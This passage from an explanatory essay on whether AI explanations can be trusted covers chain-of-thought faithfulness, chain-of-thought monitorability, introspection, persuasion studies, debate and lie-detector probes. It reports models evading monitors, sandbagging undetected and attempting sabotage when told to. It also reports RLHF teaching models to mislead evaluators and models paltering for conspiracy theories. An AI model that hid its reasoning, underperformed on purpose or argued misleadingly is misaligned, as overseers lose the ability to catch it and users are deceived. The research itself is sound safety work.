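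### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model could use a hint without mentioning it in its chain of thought, or mention one it didn't use. To test directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the text says, the model probably didn't need the text. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more recent work by Boppana and colleagues, who describe some reasoning as "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

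However, a chain of thought can be unused without being misleading. A model that can multiply 7 by 8 without written working will still answer correctly if its working is deleted. The test may therefore partly measure how easy the question is for the model, a concern raised in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). When the model can't solve a problem without written working, the working has to contribute to the solution.

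This is the basis of the main defence of chains of thought. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating them as a scratchpad, not as testimony. It argues that the hints in earlier experiments were too simple to reveal much. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is unsurprising. METR's researchers instead used mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and supplied clues that ranged from obvious to difficult. One difficult clue was an email saying that the answer was four more than the solution to an attached brainteaser. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

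METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The explanation fails a strict test because the model lied about where the numbers came from. METR still counts it as faithful in the relaxed sense because an overseer can see every step of the calculation. If the model had attributed 23 to divine inspiration, the explanation would have failed both tests.

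By the relaxed definition, METR found at most three unfaithful cases among the 21,272 in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. By the strict definition, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. METR had written an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, and this prompt may have made the models more willing to discuss the clues, but the results held up against modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning.

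METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and asked it whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the cases with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those without. This is impressive, but the share of false alarms among its flags would depend on how rare the behaviour is. If one answer in 100 used a clue, 10,000 answers would include 100 such cases, and the detector would catch about 99. It would also wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900. Only about one flag in five would be right, so somebody would still have to check each one.

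METR's result shows that a chain of thought can contain useful evidence even when the model's description of its own motives is false. This evidence is strongest for behaviour that requires many steps, such as planning sabotage. A slight bias towards the user's opinion requires no planning and may leave no trace in the text.

### When models need to write less

The defence also weakens as models get better at working without writing down their reasoning. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but that changes in training or scale could undermine this.

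In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

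Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so it shows Astra's abilities rather than its usual behavior. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the model can't yet consistently obscure its methods on harder problems. That fits METR's argument, since harder problems give the model more to write down. But what counts as a hard problem changes from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later system card, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

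Greater ability is only part of the reason. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra also lists architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller one is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. According to the same study, control over a chain of thought doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

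Astra also uses *looped Transformers*, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, and so do more computation between one written word and the next. Safety researchers interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, which might eventually lead to models that reason in steps nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard to prevent this.

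### Asking the model how it did a sum

People can also ask a model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues mapped the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with its actual computation. Two sets of features worked on the sum in parallel. One estimated that the result was in the low nineties. The other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

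Claude's answer is true, but its explanation is unfaithful. "I carried the one" is also a false statement about the model, so Claude was not truthful in making it, though it may have been honest. Claude learned to add during training, without anyone describing its circuits to it, and it separately learned from human writing how people explain addition. If it has beliefs about how it adds, it would be natural for it to believe that it uses the school method. In Evans and colleagues' terms, the model would then be honest but deluded about itself. Nothing in the example suggests that it knew about the parallel paths and concealed them.

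It is less clear whether this was a negligent falsehood. No model of the time could have reported its own addition circuit from memory. But a model could feasibly have detected that it lacked this information, and replied that the school method shows why 95 is correct but may not be how the model reached that answer. Developers could train models to make this distinction without understanding any of their circuits.

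If a model writes out the digits and the carry before answering, it can use that text to produce the answer. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. The explanation may still correctly describe how the model got there, but only if the model has retained or can reconstruct something about the earlier computation.

### Can models observe their own states?

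To find out whether a model has any such access, researchers need to know what is happening inside it when they ask. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) used steering to introduce a known concept. He recorded the activations that correspond to the concept, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A correct reply would name the concept.

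At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In the successful trials, it reported that something was unusual before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check that the injections didn't just make the model say yes to everything.

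These controls make it hard to dismiss the successes as lucky guesses or role-play. Something in the model's state influenced its report in the right way. But the model missed about four injections in five, even with the most favourable settings the researcher could choose. An unnaturally strong concept may also be easier to detect than the ordinary steps of a calculation, so a model that notices "bread" is unusually active may still be unable to explain how two circuits combine to give 95.

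A model may also detect more than it reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. When asked afterwards, the model usually denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained signs of the injection, which faded in the last layers before the output. When the prompt included an accurate account of how introspection in such a model could work, detection rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms. The weights were the same, so the model's ability can't have changed. A denial may therefore reflect the wording of the question or the model's training as much as a lack of information.

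### Training models to explain themselves

If models have some access to their own states, training might teach them to use it. But self-knowledge is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A model trained on a thousand examples of its own behaviour may predict the next example well, but so may another model trained on the same examples.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same record of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly about half the time, while GPT-4o did so only about a third of the time. Llama apparently had information about itself that the record didn't contain. But the advantage appeared on simple tasks, and predicting an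 answer isn't the same as explaining it, just as a person can be sure they'll choose coffee tomorrow without knowing why they like it.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to process explanations. They trained GPT-4o and its smaller version to choose between options such as apartments according to randomly assigned preferences, for example with a heavy weight on ceiling height and a light one on distance to the park. Nobody told the models the weights, and because the weights were random, the models couldn't infer them from common sense about what people want in a home. When asked afterwards, the models reported the weights with some accuracy. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, including about preferences that this training hadn't covered.

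This shows that a model can learn to describe something that affects its choices. But the weights describe what those choices depend on, not how the model computes them. Two models could give ceiling height the same weight but use it in quite different calculations, just as Claude and a schoolchild both get 95 by different methods.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers used interpretability tools to find what a model's features respond to, how its output changes when certain activations are replaced, and which parts of the input affect its answer. They then used these results to train models to describe such findings in words. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds better than chance, though far from perfectly. A model generally explained itself better than another model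 explained it, even when the other model was more capable.

That last comparison is the important control because it suggests that the explanations draw partly on the model's own internals. The method can teach a model to repeat and extend what the interpretability tools reveal, but if the tools misread a feature, the model will learn the mistake. Its report may then be another honest falsehood. Researchers would also have to verify reports about kinds of computation that the training examples didn't cover, which are the reports they would most like to have.

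### What System T could tell an examiner

System T, the hypothetical opaque network that makes only true statements, would never claim to have carried the one if it hadn't. But if it detected its own states as rarely as Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts, it would usually have to reply that it didn't know how it reached an answer. That reply would be more useful than a fluent but made-up explanation, because the examiner would know to look for evidence elsewhere. Even if T did know how it reached an answer, it could refuse to explain without saying anything false.

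An examiner of a real system also doesn't know whether it resembles T when it talks about itself. A perfect record on geography won't settle this, because a model can be right about Canberra and wrong about how it found the answer. She has to compare some of its self-reports with computations she can observe or has arranged herself, as the experiments with sums and injected concepts did.

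## Do explanations lead people to true answers, or only persuade them?

An explanation that misdescribes how a system reached its answer can still be a good argument for that answer. Evans and colleagues think AI systems would be pushed towards truth if they had to argue for everything they stated. In their view, a good explanation has to consist of true statements, and it is difficult to justify a falsehood using only true statements. They also expect systems to get better at finding the truth and at arguing for it together, because both require a good grasp of evidence.

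How difficult it is to defend a falsehood depends on the kind of argument.

### Proofs and selected evidence

A system cannot validly deduce a false answer from true premises. Suppose a driver asks whether her car can cover 700 kilometres on a full tank. The tank holds 50 litres and the car uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres, so the trip needs 56 litres and the true answer is no. To support a yes with a valid deduction, the system would have to state a false premise, such as that the car uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres, so that the trip would need only 49 litres. The driver can check that figure in the manual.

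Evidence is different. Suppose researchers have run 20 independent trials of a supplement, and a system tells a user that a randomised trial found that it improves memory. A trial has a 5 per cent chance of a positive result if the supplement is useless and an 80 per cent chance if it works. The user starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that it works, which is odds of 1 to 4. If she assumes that the system picked a trial at random, her new odds are

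$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} = 4$$

or a probability of 80 per cent. But suppose the system searched all 20 trials for a positive one. It would almost certainly find one if the supplement works, and would find one with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$ even if it is useless. Her odds should then be

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{0.64} \approx 0.39$$

or a probability of about 28 per cent. The system's statement is true either way, but it is strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in the other. The user could ask about other trials, but she may not think to.

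### A truthful advocate for a false conclusion

The nearest thing to a direct test of the claim comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

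| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

Telling the model to be accurate cut its success at promoting the theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly affected its success at debunking them. Part of the reason is the pressure that Evans and colleagues describe. The model did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

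In the other 85 per cent of conversations, the model did argue for the theory, and its effect was 64 per cent as large as the standard version's. Some of its claims were still false, so true claims may not account for the whole effect. But belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. The model emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, as the system in the supplement example did. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead.

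The fourth experiment tested newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 because it usually ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. Because the researchers asked for one-sided arguments, these results show what an operator could get the models to do, not how often they mislead people unprompted. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect and brought belief below its starting level.

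In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84), so they could not have protected themselves by trusting whichever arguments seemed better.

### What readers do with an explanation

Most explanations come from models that haven't been told to mislead. Researchers often hope these explanations will increase trust, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. An explanation can increase this kind of trust whether or not the conclusions are true, so experiments have to measure how people respond to right and wrong answers separately.

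*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did this with 80 crowdworkers and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each participant judged whether 20 claims were true, all of which other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or both. A fifth saw one ChatGPT argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The table separates the claims for which the verdict in ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right from those for which it was wrong.

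| What participants saw | Their accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Their accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74 per cent) as with passages (73 per cent), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than those who had no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by copying every one.

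These figures suggest that, if readers keep responding in the same way, explanations will produce higher average accuracy than passages once the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Explanations from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would help readers, but readers would still miss most of its errors.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but explanations from GPT-4o, a stronger model, had a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They used GPT-4o to write explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Each participant saw right and wrong answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

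Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent and with its wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) Sources alone raised agreement with right answers to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2 per cent. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and people's average accuracy was 44.5 per cent with neither addition, 47.7 with an explanation, 52.6 with sources and 51.5 with both. Explanations therefore improved accuracy a little, but sources improved it more because they made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

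This is surprising, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People who did click got more questions right (60.1 per cent, against 49.2 per cent when they did not), though this may be because careful people click more. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and users of an actual chatbot can't assume that theirs will be.

Readers were better at noticing contradictions. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of South Americans in Brazil. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself like this, 69.7 per cent of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the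 difference may partly reflect those particular questions. But Si and colleagues similarly found that participants who saw only an explanation and rejected a wrong one most often cited self-contradiction as their reason.

### Are false explanations more convincing than true ones?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared true and false explanations. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of these labels were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

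In the preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong verdict from an AI raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points on its own, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation by a further 0.72. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly easier to mislead with an explanation.

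Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than true ones did, and concluded that false explanations were more persuasive. The limits of the rating scale may be a simpler reason. Someone who has already rated a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point if the system agrees, but three if it disagrees. If most people lean the right way to begin with, false explanations can therefore shift their ratings further. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing theories that people were unsure about. They found no significant difference between how far GPT-4o moved people toward a theory and how far it moved them away from it, unless they told it to be accurate.

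A false explanation was less effective when it was logically invalid, meaning that its premises would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. This fits the results on contradictions. Readers can often tell from the text alone that an argument is invalid or contradicts itself, but not whether its premises are true or what the writer left out.

The preprint, which used trivia questions as well as headlines, contains an unintended example. An illustration labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that black boxes are painted bright orange as deceptive. Black boxes are in fact bright orange, so the labels are reversed. The published version covers only the headlines.

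### Training a model on human approval

If people accept wrong answers that come with good arguments, training a model to please them may teach it to produce such arguments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. The ratings are meant to reflect quality, but they also reward answers that only look right.

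In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF.

After training, evaluators approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. With a more general set of human preferences as the reward, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to use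 subtly faulty reasoning. The programming model wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

The setup probably exaggerated the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but Llama 2, the model that answered the questions, normally handled only 4,096 at a time. Unless the researchers extended this limit, the model often could not process the whole passage, so it may have been much easier for it to learn to sound persuasive than to answer correctly. The programming reward also counted only the two simplest tests, so training could reward programs that failed the rest. Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving models the evidence and testing more thoroughly, but on hard questions they still depend on people's judgement.

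The same pressure has since affected a commercial product. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had limited flattery. The problem was excessive agreement more than false arguments, but in both cases the model learned what people approve of.

### Can debate favour the truth?

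The user in the supplement example would have been much safer if a second system had been looking for the other 19 trials. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method based on this idea, called *debate*, which Evans and colleagues mention as a possible route to truthful AI. Two models argue for opposing answers and respond to each other over several rounds. A judge who knows less than they do picks a winner, and training rewards each debater for winning. Irving and colleagues hope that refuting a falsehood is easier than defending one, in which case debaters would do best by arguing for the truth.

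Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story, but the judge could see only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. When a debater quoted the story, the judge could tell whether the quotation was genuine. With no help, human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time and model judges 48 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With debate, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and model judges 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, although Wen's results might lead one to fear the opposite.

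The exchange between debaters seems to matter, because opposing arguments are less useful without it. In Si's experiment, arguments for both sides helped readers when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but left them worse off when it was right. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. The argument against it was that he ranks fifth, which is correct, and the argument for it was only a repetition of the claim. Neither argument included a response to the other, so the reader had no way to choose. In Khan's experiment, a debater could have asked for a quotation.

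Later tests have been less favourable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate therefore seems most useful when the judge hasn't seen the evidence, and less reliable when the judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

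A debater may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The other can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but may be unable to say which range contains a factor. The judge can run that test herself, but other questions may have no such test, and then she sees only a long argument in which nobody can identify a faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Researchers have proposed forms of debate that avoid it under certain mathematical assumptions, but nobody knows how often real arguments satisfy them.

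### What readable solutions cost

*Prover-verifier training* tries to make a model's solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied it to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. It works in repeated rounds:

1. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. As the helpful prover, it gets a reward for correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it gets a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
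2. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the latest sneaky ones.
3. The prover trains against the improved verifier.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for it to check. Human evaluators with limited time also became more accurate at judging helpful solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier. But they became less accurate at judging sneaky ones, so the method also trains the ability to deceive people, which a developer would have to keep out of the finished product.

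The helpful prover wrote more readable solutions, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained only to get the right answer. People found that second model's solutions harder to judge. Suppose the second model makes 20 errors in 100 problems and the helpful prover makes 30. If readers catch a quarter of the second model's errors, they miss 15. They would miss fewer with the helpful prover only if they caught more than half of its errors, so the second model is better for a user who never checks.

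Prover-verifier training also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are wrong. School mathematics has plenty of such problems, but developers would have to hope that what the model learns about writing clearly carries over to questions nobody can yet answer.

### Can an explanation show that one medical decision is right?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanations can't show a doctor whether a recommendation for a particular patient is right. Their main example is a heat map on a chest X-ray that a system has classed as showing pneumonia. The map may highlight the right part of the lung, but it doesn't show whether the system responded to signs of infection, the edge of the heart or some quirk of the image. The doctor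 is likely to assume that the system used the signs she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues think that explanations can still help developers find faults in a system, but that doctors and patients should rely on thorough testing.

This objection is strongest against heat maps, which give no argument for the system's conclusion. A rationalising explanation can give the doctor something to check. For example, a system might justify a standard dose on the grounds that the patient's kidneys are working normally, when last week's blood test shows that they aren't. The dose might still be right, but the doctor can't rely on that reason for it, and she knows what to look into. Tests of the system's accuracy alone would have shown her only how often it is right about patients in general.

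If the doctor finds no false premise, she learns less than if she had found one, because the system may have left out an allergy, which a list of correct facts about kidneys would not reveal. She also has to check the premises, and most of Kim's participants did not check even when the sources were one click away. A hospital could test whether explanations help by giving some doctors only the recommendations and others the recommendations with reasons. It would need to count both the right and the wrong recommendations each group accepted, since a persuasive explanation can increase both.

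## Can a model's internals show that it is lying or mistaken?

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that a museum is open on Mondays. The model may have learned the right hours but stated the wrong ones because an operator told it to keep visitors coming, or it may have learned the wrong hours from an old web page. The visitor reads the same sentence either way, but if the model is lying, someone who can read its activations might find a conflict between its statement and its belief. A mistaken model believes what it says, so there is no such conflict.

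One form of transparency that Evans and colleagues hoped for was a lie detector for AI, which would look for a mismatch between what a system states and what it believes. They noted that a system that became deluded after a distribution shift could state many falsehoods without being detected, because it would believe them. Their definition of an AI "lie" does not depend on belief, but researchers who build detectors use the word in its ordinary sense, for a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

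*Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that a model's sincere mistakes can be hard to detect from its internals. The researchers gave models false facts in the prompt or through further training on documents that presented the falsehoods as true. Standard truth probes, trained on general knowledge, often classed the false facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. Probes trained specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge caught most of them, but missed the most plausible ones that the models had learned from documents.

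But many ordinary errors are guesses, and a guess may look different inside the model from something it has learned. Bao and colleagues used probes trained on simple statements to pick out a model's more reliable answers to questions. This could not have worked if every wrong answer had looked like a learned fact inside the model. Internals can therefore expose some mistakes, but probably not those made with high confidence.

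### How researchers train a probe

A typical probe for lies takes five steps:

1. Collect examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest replies to the same questions.
2. Run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the reply. Each example becomes a list of numbers, $h$.
3. Find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for lies and low for honest replies.
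4. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, often by checking how ordinary, harmless replies score.
5. Test the probe on new examples, preferably of a different kind.

The weighted sum is the probe's score. For a linear probe, the most common type, it is

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. One way to find the weights is *logistic regression*. It turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s(h)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labelled lies get high probabilities and the honest replies low ones. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of honest replies from those of lies, and scales the result to length 1:

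$$w = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{lie}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{lie}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} \rVert}$$

For example, suppose a model has only two activations, which average (4, 5) for lies and (1, 1) for honest replies. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). With $b$ set to zero, the average lie scores 6.4 and the average honest reply scores 1.4. A new reply with activations (3, 4) scores 5.0, which is closer to the average for lies.

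A real model produces thousands of numbers per token, and these often outnumber the researchers' training examples. When they do, many different ways of weighting these numbers will separate the examples perfectly, and some will have nothing to do with lying.

### What the score means

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

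A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it detected only 18.9 per cent. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe had no access to Gemini's activations, so it must have responded to signs of falsification in the text.

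Even a good detector raises many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the lies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest replies. It catches 95 lies and flags 495 of the 9,900 honest replies, which makes 590 alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%$$

Catching all 100 lies would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent, which is why researchers often set the threshold at 1 per cent. If only one reply in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 2 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be correct. In the original example, the detector would still be useful to an investigator who can check 590 replies but not 10,000, but a single alarm would be a poor reason to accuse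 a model or its developer of lying.

Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also make a detector look much better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026), they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

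### The early probes and an objection

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. This would be valuable on questions whose answers nobody knows. They turned each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and looked for a probe that gave each text a probability $p$ and made this quantity small:

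$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The other term stops the probe from reaching that total by giving both texts a probability of 0.5. A probe that tracks truth can meet both conditions, but so can one that tracks any other property that exactly one text in each pair has, such as being the answer most people would give.

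In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent statements labelled true or false, on subjects such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. A flat boundary in the models' activations separated the true statements from the false ones, and probes trained on one subject often worked on others. This suggested that models have a "truth direction", a single pattern of activations that distinguishes what they treat as true from what they treat as false.

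Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann disputed such conclusions in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They showed that earlier probes could fail on negated statements. For example, a probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" as true may misclassify "Paris is not in France". They also raised a conceptual objection. True statements in a training set share other properties, and may, for instance, be more widely believed than the false ones or more likely to appear in print. Even if the model had beliefs, a probe that learned one of these properties instead of truth would score just as well, and testing it on more statements of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

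Bao and colleagues later attributed the probes' failures with negation to the models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Meta's Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. This answers the objection about negation but not the conceptual one, because a probe could handle negation and still track what people widely believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which relies on truth probes, also acknowledges that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

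### Do probes track truth or obedience?

To separate truth from such properties, researchers need examples in which the two conflict. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) created such examples with role-play. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each persona got about 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun. The models answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which produced 8,916 responses in all.

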